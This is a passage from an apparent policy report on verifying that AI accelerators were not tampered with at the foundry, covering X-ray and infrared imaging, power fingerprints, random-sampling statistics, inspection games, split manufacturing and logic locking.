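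Researchers have come closest to this with X-rays. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) claim that the method they helped develop can find any hardware Trojan, but measurements from the same project suggest that it could take a very long time to find one in an AI accelerator.

### How X-ray ptychography works

X-rays travel much further into a chip than electrons do, so they can reach buried wiring with the layers above it still in place. But they are hard to focus, and Mirko Holler, a physicist at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland, says in EPFL's *X-ray world record* that no available X-ray lens can resolve structures as small as those in a modern chip. X-ray ptychography gets around this by computing a fine image from many overlapping diffraction patterns.

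The method needs a coherent beam, meaning one whose waves stay in step, as a laser's do. Strong coherent X-rays come from synchrotrons, large ring-shaped accelerators where magnets bend the path of very fast electrons, making them give off radiation. A lens narrows the beam to a spot a few micrometers wide, and a motorized stage moves the chip so that the spot covers a series of overlapping areas. At each position, the chip's wires scatter the X-rays, the scattered waves interfere, and a detector several meters away records the resulting pattern.

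The detector measures only the brightness of the waves. It loses their phase, which carries information about how much each part of the chip delayed them, and without the phase many different structures could explain a single pattern. Leaving out background noise and changes in the beam's strength, Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026), in *BeST*, model the pattern at stop *j* as

*I*ⱼ = |F[*P*(*x* − *t*ⱼ) × *T*(*x*)]|²

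Here *P* is the shape of the beam, *t*ⱼ is its position, and *T* is the chip's effect on a wave passing through point *x*. F is the Fourier transform, which converts the wave leaving the chip into the wave arriving at the detector. Squaring removes the phase, but the spots overlap, so each point of the chip contributes to several patterns, and a computer can adjust *T* until one image fits them all.

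Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe (2021), in *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits*, describe an early scan of a chip made on a 110-nanometer process. The instrument used a spot 10 micrometers wide, moved in steps of about 3.5 micrometers, and recorded almost 12,000 patterns in 70 minutes. The scan covered an area of 500 by 290 micrometers at a resolution of 40 nanometers. It produced a flat picture with all the layers overlaid. To separate the layers, the operator takes such pictures from many angles and combines them into a three-dimensional image, much as a hospital CT scanner does.

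### What the Swiss experiments imaged

In 2017 the PSI team published three-dimensional images of the wiring in an off-the-shelf Intel Pentium processor. Intel made the processor on a 22-nanometer process, and the images had a resolution of about 15 nanometers. But the X-rays could penetrate only about 30 micrometers of chip, so the researchers first cut out a cylinder 10 micrometers wide, a step that Levi and Aeppli call destructive.

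The team developed a second method, laminography, to avoid the cutting. A chip is thin from front to back but far too wide for X-rays to cross from side to side. The researchers therefore tilted the chip relative to the beam and turned it about an axis perpendicular to its surface, which kept the beam's path through it fairly short. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) reports two scans of a chip made on a 16-nanometer process. An overview of a square 300 micrometers wide took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nanometers. A close-up of a circle 40 micrometers across took 60 hours at 19 nanometers.

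The close-up was sharp enough for software to extract part of the lowest wiring layer and confirm that its connections matched the layout. When the researchers then put a false pattern into a small part of the design file, the software found the mismatch. This is promising because X-rays can reveal a rerouted wire, which electron microscope images taken from the back of a chip would miss. But the demonstration covered only part of one layer and did not establish a rate of misses or false alarms.

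The chip in these scans stayed in one piece, but the researchers had to polish the silicon on its back down to 20 micrometers to let enough X-rays through.

In 2024 a team led by Tomas Aidukas at PSI reached a resolution of 4 nanometers. The researchers had found that a slight wobble in the beam was blurring the patterns. They used a faster detector to take many short exposures at each stop, and an algorithm grouped the exposures by the beam's position before adding them together. The chip was an AMD Ryzen processor, which TSMC makes on a 7-nanometer process, according to Tom's Hardware. Of the chips in these tests, its process is the closest to the H100's 4-nanometer process. The sample was again only a fragment, less than 5 micrometers across, which the team cut out with a focused ion beam, according to EPFL.

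Laminography might leave an AI die intact, but the accelerator probably wouldn't survive. A standard 300-millimeter wafer is about 775 micrometers thick, so a laboratory would have to remove most of the silicon behind the circuit. Technicians would first have to take the die off the base it shares with its memory, and they would be unlikely to get the package working again. X-rays can also trap charge in a transistor's insulation, which may stop the transistor from working even though its shape hasn't changed.

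Because these methods leave the die whole, the verifier would still have it as evidence after imaging. American and Chinese laboratories could each scan it, then scan it again if they disagreed. Delayering destroys the die, so they would have to resolve any disagreement from the images alone.

### How long a whole accelerator would take

Scaling up each experiment to the H100's 814 square millimeters, with one instrument running day and night, gives the following times.

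| Method | Chip's process | Resolution | Region imaged | Time taken | Time for an H100 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat scan | 110 nm | 40 nm, layers merged | 500 × 290 µm | 70 minutes | 9 months |
| Laminography, overview | 16 nm | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours | 31 years |
| Laminography, close-up | 16 nm | 19 nm | Circle 40 µm across | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
| Tomography of a fragment | 7 nm | 4 nm | Piece about 5 µm across | 40 hours | 190,000 years |

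The last method would also require cutting the die into about 40 million pieces. Even the laminography close-up is much slower than the single electron microscope considered earlier, which would take about 70 years to image all the layers.

Levi and Aeppli concede that scanning a whole chip at the highest resolution would be impractical and recommend zooming in on an area of interest, which suits a small governance feature. One of the licence-checking blocks described earlier would occupy about 400 square micrometers, less than a third of the area of the close-up, so one 60-hour scan would cover it. Scanning ten randomly chosen blocks would take 25 days, not counting the time to scan the wires that connect them to the rest of the chip.

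Brighter synchrotrons should shorten these times. Physics Today (2024) reported that an upgrade at PSI, then due for completion in 2025, could in theory reduce the 40 hours to one. That would cut the laminography estimate from 4,400 years to 110. Holler and colleagues expected better sources and optics to increase the usable X-rays 10,000-fold. If scans sped up by as much, an H100 would take about five months at 19 nanometers. But each 40-micrometer circle would have to be scanned in about 22 seconds, which might be too fast for the stage and detector. The team itself made a more cautious projection of under 30 hours per square millimeter at a resolution of 50 nanometers. At 30 hours per square millimeter, the H100 would take 2.8 years.

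Recent work has improved parts of the method, but whole-chip scans are still impractical. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, say that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They propose to save time by making use of chips' flat layers.

Reconstruction also takes a lot of computing. For the small region of a 40-nanometer microcontroller that Gruen and colleagues scanned, an ordinary three-dimensional grid would have more than 32 billion unknown values. They built the image from adjustable ellipsoids instead, which made the description 15 times more compact. Their method also recovered the circuit from data with position errors that had made the usual procedure fail.

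*Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports a resolution below 8 nanometers at HEPS, a new synchrotron near Beijing. The sample was a test chart, so the result doesn't show that the method works as well on a chip. But the X-rays had twice the energy of those in the 110-nanometer scan and would penetrate several times as much silicon, which might reduce the need for thinning. China may also be more willing to trust scans from its own synchrotron than from a foreign one.

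*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, imaged part of a chip with X-rays without a synchrotron. They coated the back of the chip with platinum and aimed an electron beam at it, producing X-rays that passed through the circuit to a detector. In just over ten hours they imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers, covering an area roughly the size of one licence-checking block. But the chip came from a 130-nanometer process, and the resolution was 75 to 80 nanometers, far too coarse for the H100's cells. The researchers had also thinned the sample from both sides, leaving only six layers of circuitry.

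### Infrared light through the back of the chip

Infrared inspection is much cheaper and can leave the chip in working order. Silicon is fairly transparent at wavelengths a little over 1,000 nanometers, so a camera can photograph the circuit through the back of a die. Andrew Huang, an engineer who designs open-source hardware, showed in 2023 that a lightly modified digital camera and an infrared lamp can take these images. The H100's die sits face down on its base, so inspectors could probably reach its back by removing the cooler.

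The wavelength of the light limits how much detail the camera can capture. A microscope can separate details down to about λ/(2NA), where λ is the wavelength and NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For 1,050-nanometer light and a very good lens with an NA of 0.9, the limit is about 580 nanometers. At the H100's average density, a square of that width contains about 33 transistors.

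An inspector could therefore check the position of large blocks and notice a sizable extra circuit, but would miss a swapped cell. Dorschel and colleagues likewise cite limited resolution as the weakness of non-destructive methods that don't need a synchrotron. Huang proposes combining the pictures with self-tests. The tests check that the expected circuit works, and the pictures rule out the extra circuitry that a Trojan might need to get past the tests. This is a good defense against large additions, but a Trojan the size of a single gate, as in the A2 attack, would be too small to see.

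### Power fingerprints

Side-channel analysis also leaves the chip whole. An inspector can, for example, compare the power a chip draws while running a fixed program with measurements from chips known to be good. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, propose this as a quick first check, after which suspicious chips would go to a laboratory. They trained a neural network on a microcontroller's normal power use to flag departures from it. They tested it by altering the microcontroller's software, so the results give little evidence of whether the method would catch a change to the circuit. They included one alteration, a hidden command that the test program never used, as an example of what the method cannot detect.

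Their target is a false alarm rate of 1 to 5 percent. Among 100,000 accelerators, that rate would produce 1,000 to 5,000 false alarms, and taking those chips apart would destroy $30 million to $150 million of hardware.

Suppose normal manufacturing variation gives the power use of good chips a standard deviation of 5 percent, and a Trojan adds 0.01 percent. The altered chips would then differ from the others by an average of 0.002 standard deviations, and no alarm threshold could usefully separate the two groups. More targeted measurements could reduce the variation, but chips also change as they age. Thummala and colleagues add that new firmware may require new reference measurements.

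If the foundry altered every chip, the network would learn to treat the Trojan as normal. A verifier could avoid this by measuring a few chips before taking them apart. If those chips matched the layout, their measurements could serve as the reference for the chips still in use. This could help catch a foundry that altered only a few wafers, if the change noticeably affected the chips' power use.

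### Measurements from the production line

IBM has proposed looking for tampering while the foundry is still making the chip. NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026) summarizes a January 27, 2026, talk in which IBM's Effendi Leobandung described a non-destructive method based on in-line data. These are measurements a foundry takes between manufacturing steps, such as film thickness or line width. Their advantage over later inspection is that the instruments can examine each layer before the next one covers it. They might also reveal a change to the doping.

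The summary gives no error rate, and the method would probably miss at least one kind of tampering. If someone altered the layout before the foundry made its masks, the wafers could still match what the foundry expected. To find the change, someone would have to compare the measurements with the designer's original file.

The foundry normally owns or operates the instruments, decides which wafers to measure and stores the results. Like the Defense Department's data checks, the method is therefore much weaker against the foundry's managers than against a rogue engineer. The managers could attach readings from a clean wafer to the record of an altered one. Foundries are also reluctant to share such data, though large customers might be able to get it. Speakers from Google and Microsoft said at the same event that cloud providers have to verify their hardware and can't do it alone.

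Measuring instruments could sign each reading with a key that the foundry doesn't hold. Many of these machines come from outside suppliers, such as KLA in the United States, so a supplier or an inspectorate could manage the keys. Signatures would prevent the foundry from editing the readings later, but it could still measure a clean wafer in place of an altered one. To prevent that, the verifier would have to choose the wafers itself and track them through the rest of production, probably with its own inspectors or cameras inside the factory.

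## Inspecting a random sample to deter tampering

Every inspection method that can find a swapped cell is too slow to use on millions of chips, so inspectors would have to examine a few and draw conclusions about the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests picking a small number of finished chips at random and confirming that each matches the intended design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes much the same.

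Inspecting a random sample of a few hundred chips leaves nearly all chips unexamined, so its main use is to make tampering risky. It is therefore relevant to the sceptic's fourth premise, that someone able to alter chips has a motive that outweighs the risk of exposure.

### How many chips to open

Suppose a lot of *N* chips contains *K* altered ones. Inspectors open *n* chips at random and, for now, recognize every alteration they see. The first chip is sound with probability (*N* − *K*)/*N*. If it is, the second is sound with probability (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1), because one sound chip has gone, and so on. Multiplying the *n* fractions gives the chance that the inspectors find nothing. Their chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

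*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

In practice inspectors will miss some alterations. Let *d* be the detection probability per chip. If the sample contains *k* altered chips and the misses are independent, the inspectors miss them all with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*. Averaging over the possible values of *k* gives the exact formula

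*P* = 1 − Σₖ [C(*K*, *k*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*)] × (1 − *d*)^*k*.

When the sample is a tiny part of the lot, opening one chip barely changes the odds for the next. Each inspection then has a chance of about *fd* of revealing the tampering, where *f* = *K*/*N* is the altered share, and the formula becomes

*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*.

Petrie's off-switch aims to prevent the misuse of 10,000 or more chips. If 10,000 chips in a million have been altered and inspection always reveals an alteration, inspectors need to check 299 chips for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip (ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up). The exact formula also gives 299. If each inspection has a 90 percent chance of revealing an alteration, they need to check 332.

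The IAEA uses a similar approximation for nuclear material. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact formula saves at most three samples in any case that matters for safeguards. Three accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $90,000, so the exact calculation might still be worth doing for chips.

| Altered chips | Detection probability per chip | Sample for 95 percent | Chips destroyed, at $30,000 each |
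|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 in a million | 100% | 299 | $9 million |
| 10,000 in a million | 90% | 332 | $10 million |
| 10,000 in a million | 50% | 598 | $18 million |
| 1,600 in 4 million | 100% | About 7,500 | $225 million |
| Every chip | 90% | 2 | $60,000 |
| Every chip | 50% | 5 | $150,000 |
| Any number | 0% | No sample is enough | – |

The number of chips to inspect depends on the share that were altered, not on the size of the lot. If 1 percent of 10 million chips were altered, inspecting 299 would still be enough. A change to a mask that prints every chip is the easiest to catch, because inspecting a few chips is enough. The hardest case in the table is when only the 1,600 chips needed for the hidden six-month training run described earlier are altered. Even then, the chips destroyed by inspection would cost less than 0.2 percent as much as replacing all 4 million.

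### When opening more chips does not help

If *d* is zero, *P* is zero for every *n*. This could happen if a foundry swapped an inverter for a buffer that looks identical under the microscope, because every inspection would miss the swap. Opening a second chip helps if dust caused the first miss.

A verifier usually won't know which kind of miss to expect. Suppose its experts think there is a probability *q* that the adversary's change is one their method can reveal at all. Then

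*P* = *q* × [1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*],

which can never exceed *q*. If *q* is 50 percent, the inspectors could open every chip in the lot and still have only an even chance of finding the tampering. Past a few hundred chips, money would be better spent on a second kind of inspection than on a larger sample.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with spent reactor fuel. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) considers a pond with 2,500 fuel assemblies. Each has 96 pins, which together hold 2 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. A state could collect that much by taking every pin from 4 assemblies or one pin from each of 384.

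The inspectors have three instruments. A handheld viewer takes an experienced inspector 3 seconds per assembly but reveals a theft only if all the pins are gone. A digital camera takes a minute or two and works if at least 30 percent are missing. A gamma-ray scanner takes seven minutes and can reveal one missing pin. If inspectors check 10 assemblies with the viewer, 65 with the camera and 25 with the scanner, a state that takes 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies has an 87 percent chance of going undetected. Extra checks with the viewer or camera would not reduce that chance. The inspectors need 379 scans, 543 camera checks and 172 viewer checks to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the theft however the state divides it among assemblies.

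A cheater with AI chips has a similar choice between using 1,600 chips that record none of their work and 16,000 that leave out a tenth of it. Running a calculation of known size would expose the chips that record nothing, without damaging any chips. It might miss those that leave out a tenth, but dissecting about 750 chips would then give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, if inspection were perfect. The cheater would probably do best with a counter that works normally until it receives a secret signal. Such a counter would pass the test, so inspectors would again have to look for just 1,600 chips.

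Inspectors can also make their choice of tests unpredictable. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) models a manufacturer that picks one type of Trojan to insert and a buyer that can test for only some types. If the buyer always ran the same tests, the manufacturer would choose a Trojan they miss, so the buyer does better by choosing tests at random. The model assumes that a test for the inserted type always detects it. Random testing would not help with a change that none of the available tests can reveal.

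### The price of a sample

For most of these samples, the laboratory would cost more than the chips. A single electron microscope would take about 70 years to image one H100 completely, and nearly 21,000 years to image 299. Finishing in one year would require nearly 21,000 microscopes, which would cost $63 billion at the $3 million each assumed earlier.

Imaging one licence-checking block on each chip is much more practical than imaging whole chips. At under an hour of beam time per block, one microscope could image 299 blocks in about 12 days, not counting preparation. A verifier could therefore image one or two whole chips to look for changes that affect the entire production run, and image a small area on several hundred others. This plan would probably miss a change outside that area if the foundry made it on only a few wafers.

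Inspectors could also save money by taking bare dies at the foundry, before they are packaged. At the rough figure of $670 per good die used earlier for a domestic factory, 299 dies would cost about $200,000. But inspecting these dies would not detect tampering during packaging or shipping.

### When tampering pays

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control studies in the 1960s. The field studies situations where an inspector cannot check everything and another party may want to break the rules. A simple case is a passenger deciding whether to buy a train ticket. If the fare is 3 euros and the fine is 60, the transport company needs to check one trip in 20, because the expected fine then equals the fare. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reports that actual figures for Munich came close to this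 rule.

For chips, let *G* be what the cheater gains if nobody finds the tampering and *L* what it loses if inspectors do. Honest behavior has a payoff of zero. Cheating then has an expected payoff of (1 − *P*)*G* − *PL*, which is negative when

*P* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Avenhaus derives the same threshold for arms control treaties. Combining it with the sampling formula gives the number of chips that inspectors must open to make tampering a bad bet:

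*n* > ln(1 + *G*/*L*) / −ln(1 − *fd*).

For 10,000 altered chips in a million, the results are as follows.

| Gain compared with penalty | Chance of detection needed | Chips to open, perfect inspection | Chips to open, *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 10 | 11 |
| Equal | 50% | 69 | 77 |
| 10 times | 91% | 239 | 266 |
| 100 times | 99% | 460 | 511 |

The required sample grows slowly as the gain from tampering rises relative to the penalty. If the gain is 100 times the penalty, the verifier needs less than seven times as many chips as when the two are equal. A verifier that can't estimate *G* or *L* could therefore open 500 chips and cover a very wide range of possible values.

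This result depends on inspectors being able to recognize the change. If there is a 50 percent chance that they cannot, *P* cannot exceed 50 percent, and tampering is worthwhile whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. Deterrence also depends on the adversary's own estimate of the chance of detection. A foundry that has tested its change against the best published methods may know that *d* is close to zero while the verifier still believes it is 0.9.

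The threshold also assumes that discovery cancels the gain. If inspectors find the altered chips after the training run has finished, the cheater suffers the penalty but keeps the model. Deterrence then requires *P* > *G*/*L*, and no sample is large enough if the gain exceeds the penalty. Avenhaus also models inspections over time, where the cheater's gain grows until inspectors detect the violation. For a six-month run, inspectors should ideally finish their dissections before the chips start work.

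In another of Avenhaus's models, false alarms harm both parties, and the inspector decides each time whether to inspect. The inspected state then cheats some of the time. A heavier penalty does not change how often it cheats, because the penalty also lets the inspector check less often, which makes cheating tempting again. The inspector can solve this by committing publicly to a testing policy. If the commitment is credible, the state does best to comply.

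von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds something similar for a series of inspections. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. A chip inspectorate might therefore publish how many chips it will open and how it will judge them, keep the draw itself unpredictable, and avoid using up its budget early. Tampering with chips is harder to time than many other violations, though, because an altered chip made after the last inspection of one year could still turn up in the next year's sample.

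### What a foundry or a state would lose

In Saad and colleagues' game, the manufacturer's penalty includes a lost contract, a damaged reputation and money paid to the customer. TSMC's customers pay it tens of billions of dollars a year, so it would have a lot to lose in all three ways, and it would gain little by weakening an operation counter for its own purposes. The fourth premise therefore looks weak for a foundry acting alone.

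But customers might find it hard to leave. Nvidia could not move its orders elsewhere without giving up most of its production for years. The foundry could also blame an intruder or a rogue employee and present the tampering as a security failure. Baker and colleagues note that companies often face fairly low penalties for weak cybersecurity. Deliberate cheating can cost more, but Volkswagen remains one of the world's largest carmakers even though its emissions scandal has cost it more than 30 billion euros.

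A government could change this calculation by threatening the foundry's managers with prison if they refuse to tamper with the chips. Honesty would then no longer have a payoff of zero, and the expected penalty for tampering would have to outweigh the threat of prison. The managers might still refuse if they expected the tampering to be discovered, but a penalty that falls only on the company may not be enough to persuade them.

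An individual insider has the most to fear from prison and probably the least to gain. But finding an altered chip does not reveal who altered it. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding the change and investigators then have a 20 percent chance of identifying the person, the insider's risk of being caught is 19 percent. Good access logs at the foundry would make random sampling a stronger deterrent by helping investigators identify the person.

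For a state that has signed a treaty, the main penalty for tampering would be its rival's response. The rival might stop complying, impose sanctions or do nothing. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but the consequences were not severe enough to stop the program, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The gain is just as hard to estimate. A government that believes a secret training run would give it a decisive military advantage may accept almost any penalty. A 99 percent chance of detection would deter it only if the penalty were at least a hundredth of the gain. Saad and colleagues add that real decision makers often misjudge probabilities, so officials might take a risk that, by the formula, they should avoid.

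The IAEA says deterrence is relevant in very few cases, if any, and puts more emphasis on reassuring countries that their neighbors are complying. Sampling chips could reassure countries in the same way. It could also give a rival early warning of a violation that sampling had failed to deter.

### Who draws the sample, and when

The formulas assume that every chip in the lot has the same chance of selection. A foundry that supplies the sample itself, or learns in advance which chips will be selected, can keep altered chips out of the sample. *ZTEE*, a post by Flashbots, a research organization that works on cryptocurrency systems, proposes that the seller first enter every chip in a public register. A public source of random numbers would then determine which chips go to which laboratories, so a manufacturer could not count on its chips reaching a laboratory it had bribed.

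Two rival states could draw the sample without a third party. Each would choose a secret number and give the other a sealed copy. They would then open both and use the sum to select serial numbers from the register, so neither could steer the result alone. The register has to be complete, because the draw can't select a chip that isn't on it. Inspectors inside the factory could help by counting the wafers and dies that leave it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates inspections of chip factories, including inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year.

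Drawing the sample from a data center's racks, rather than at the foundry, can also catch changes made in packaging and chips swapped on the way. But it gives the owner more chances to cheat. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists several ways a state could hide missing nuclear material, such as borrowing material from another site during an inspection, substituting dummy fuel or tampering with the agency's cameras. A data center operator could similarly borrow untampered accelerators from another site. Inspectors could make this harder by freezing chip movements at all sites before announcing the draw.

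Once a chip has been selected, the owner and the inspectors need to prevent anyone from swapping it before the laboratory opens it. If the owner ships the chip alone, the owner could send an untampered one instead. If the inspectors take it away alone, they could replace it with an altered chip and accuse the owner. Both sides could prevent this by sealing the container together and having a representative travel with it. The chip could also sign a challenge before removal to confirm its identity, although a copied key would defeat that check.

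Owners could also swap untampered chips for compromised ones after the inspectors leave. Flashbots suggests repeating the sampling every few months, and seals on the servers could guard against swaps in between. Krieger and colleagues describe a precedent for chips that go into sealed enclosures. Spent nuclear fuel is difficult to inspect once it is in dry storage casks, so the IAEA requires a high detection probability before loading. Inspectors could likewise open a larger sample of chips just before technicians fit the enclosures, when a chip is still easy to replace.

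### Tampering aimed at one customer

A foundry that wanted to help one government could send all 1,600 altered chips to a single American data center instead of spreading them among all its customers. If the data center had 10,000 chips, 16 percent of them would be altered, and inspectors who suspected it would need to open only 18 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. Inspectors who didn't know where to look would have to open 18 chips at each of 400 such sites, destroying 7,200. That is almost as many as the 7,500 needed for a single random sample from all 4 million chips, so dividing the sample by site saves few chips unless other evidence, such as electricity use, narrows the search.

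Flashbots proposes assigning finished chips to buyers at random, so that a manufacturer cannot choose who receives the altered ones. To get 1,600 altered chips into a random delivery of 10,000, the foundry would have to alter about 16 percent of all production, or 640,000 chips out of 4 million. Inspecting a random sample of 18 chips from anywhere in that production would then probably reveal the tampering.

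Random assignment would be awkward because large customers order particular models for particular dates. But chips of the same model are interchangeable, so a warehouse could shuffle them before delivery. A state with influence over many data centers could still gather the altered chips afterwards if it could track them.

Buyers cannot solve the problem just by ordering a few extra chips and opening them. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on Flashbots' forum, points out that the buyer might be working with the manufacturer and also has to convince other people that its hardware is sound. In a treaty, the buyer is the American data center, which has to convince China.

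### Honest defects

Ordinary manufacturing faults will make some sampled chips differ from the layout. The earlier estimate of one to three false alarms per licence-checking block implies roughly 300 to 900 across 299 blocks. A person could review them in a few days, but an inspectorate that accused the foundry over each one would soon lose credibility.

When IAEA inspectors find a difference above a set threshold, it triggers an alarm and they look for the cause, according to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*. Chip inspectors could look for the cause of a discrepancy by checking the same spot on other chips from that wafer. Random faults rarely occur at the same place on several chips, while a change made by tampering with a mask would appear on every chip printed with it. A systematic manufacturing fault could also repeat, so the inspectors would have to ask whether the change would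 help someone cheat.

### When the evidence no longer exists

Suppose a Chinese laboratory takes an American accelerator apart and reports that the foundry disconnected half of its operation counter. The United States denies it. Taking the chip apart destroyed it, so the laboratory has only images, which it could have faked or taken from a different chip. Flashbots warns that a dishonest inspector could frame a manufacturer this way. A report that a chip is clean is equally hard to check, so a lazy or bribed laboratory could approve chips it never opened.

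The best remedy is to open another chip. If the foundry changed a mask that prints every chip, the United States can pick any other accelerator and inspect it independently. If the change affects only a few wafers, both sides can examine other dies from the same wafer. This requires records of which wafer each die came from, which the foundry should hand over before the draw so that it cannot alter them afterwards. Opening more chips would not settle a claim about a single altered chip, but one chip makes almost no difference to a limit on large training runs.

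Both governments could also attend the dissection and keep their own copies of the images. The workshop notes suggest a public process similar to a vote recount. Another option in the notes is to stop halfway and keep the rest of the chip as evidence. It would be difficult to prove which chip the remains came from, because a half-destroyed chip can no longer sign anything with its key. A physical watermark might connect the remains to a serial number, though the participants had not worked out how. Flashbots mentions microscopes that sign their own images, which would make forgery harder if both sides trusted the microscope's maker.

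To catch careless laboratories, both Flashbots and the workshop notes propose secretly adding some deliberately altered chips to the sample and revealing later which they were. This requires the manufacturer's help and creates working chips with known backdoors. It could also cause disputes, because if a laboratory fails to flag a supposedly altered chip, either the laboratory was careless or the manufacturer never altered the chip.

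A cheaper method is to alter the layout files instead of the chips, as Puschner and colleagues did, and give laboratories some files with false cells. This would also measure *d*. If a laboratory found the planted changes in all 30 of 30 chips, the inspectorate could be 95 percent confident that the laboratory catches at least 90 percent of changes of that kind.

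## Designs that leave the foundry less to tamper with

Designers can make tampering harder before manufacture begins. To weaken an operation counter or a licence check without getting caught, a foundry has to understand the circuit, find room for anything it adds, and hide the change from inspectors. Designers can use split manufacturing to withhold part of the circuit from the foundry, and logic locking to withhold a key that the chip needs to work. They can also fill the empty space on the chip and avoid cells that look alike under a microscope.

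### Splitting the chip between two foundries

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a second foundry adds the rest of the wiring. The transistors need the most advanced equipment, so the designer may have to buy them from a company it does not trust. The upper wiring is coarser, so a trusted foundry with older equipment can add it. The first foundry sees all the cells but not all the connections between them, so it should have more trouble finding the circuit it wants to weaken.

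*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces split manufacturing to a paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford sent to the US defense research agency DARPA around 2006. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the Trusted Integrated Chips program to develop it. *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, Polla's 2011 slides for potential contractors, set a goal of nearly 100 percent assurance that chips contained no malicious circuits. An overseas foundry would use 15 to 25 masks to make the lower layers, and a secure US facility would use one to eight more to finish the chip. The program would start with a 130-nanometer process and move toward 22 nanometers over about four years.

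Six teams designed chips for the first round, according to Semiconductor Digest's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013). GlobalFoundries made the transistors and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, added the wiring. By October 2013 the program was moving to 65 nanometers, with 28 nanometers planned for 2014. When IBM handed its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015, both steps came under the same owner.

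The method worked technically. Perez and Pagliarini report that the demonstrations had almost no faults and that performance fell by about 5 percent. In one 130-nanometer test, a split memory circuit was 25 percent smaller than a conventional one and used 12 percent less power at the same speed, but only because the designers had also reworked the memory.

Choosing where to split the chip is hard. A lower split hides more connections, but the lowest wires are nearly as fine as the transistors, and Polla acknowledges that the second foundry would need equipment as capable as the first's to make them. For a chip like the H100, an accredited 12-nanometer line could probably add only the coarser upper layers, so TSMC would see everything below them. A low split also cuts through ready-made blocks such as memories, which typically use four or five wiring layers and might have to be redesigned.

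An industry and government working group concluded in NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017) that the method would not be practical in the near future. Each pair of foundries effectively creates a new manufacturing process, which somebody has to develop and test. The companies would also have to share some of their most sensitive information with each other, and TSMC has little reason to do this with Intel, a competitor.

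Researchers also disagree about how much a split hides. Design software places connected cells close together, so an attacker can guess that a loose connection belongs to a nearby cell. In two small circuits that Perez and Pagliarini describe, such guesses recovered 92 and 98 percent of the hidden connections. When the designers moved selected wires into the hidden layers, the guesses recovered none, but the circuits grew by 8 and 17 percent and used 9 to 13 percent more power. In a much larger circuit with no extra protection, another team recovered only 12 percent. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) reports that a later attack defeated most of the protections then available. The studies use different circuits and measures, and Perez and Pagliarini consider the question unresolved.

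These results mostly assume that the foundry does not have a list of the gates and their connections. Perez and Pagliarini write that splitting the chip gives no security if the foundry has this list. This is a serious problem for governance features, because several proposals would publish the design so that rivals can audit it. Designers can try to make gates indistinguishable even to a foundry that has the list. In the most secure version of one small circuit, every gate looked the same as at least 47 others, but the wiring became almost six times as long.

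The verifier also has to trust the second foundry. An American plant could reassure the US export office but not China. If both governments trusted another foundry with a sufficiently advanced process, they could ask it to make the whole governance feature.

### Locking the circuit with a key

In logic locking, the designer adds gates that take the bits of a secret key as extra inputs. The chip works correctly only with the right key, which the designer can load after the chip leaves the foundry. For example, an XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. The foundry can see the gate but should not be able to tell which bit is correct. In a comparison of defenses against design theft, Knechtel and Patnaik (2019) say that locking protects against foundries, testing companies and end users, while ordinary split manufacturing protects only against the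 foundry that makes the transistors.

Locking has a poor record, however. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks have exposed significant weaknesses "time and again". Some attackers compare the locked design with a working chip. Others need only the design, because the software that inserts the extra gates leaves patterns that a trained model can recognize. One design-only attack recovered keys from several leading schemes with up to 100 percent accuracy.

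*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) tested other recent schemes and found that existing attacks broke them with little computing effort. It argues that only schemes based on proven cryptography will last. The paper's own scheme, SOHNI, resisted several standard attacks run for three days on one server, but a foundry could spend months and use far more computers. Karn and colleagues instead encrypt the list of gates, then add a second circuit that corrects the scrambled output. They tested their scheme only against attackers who have no working chip.

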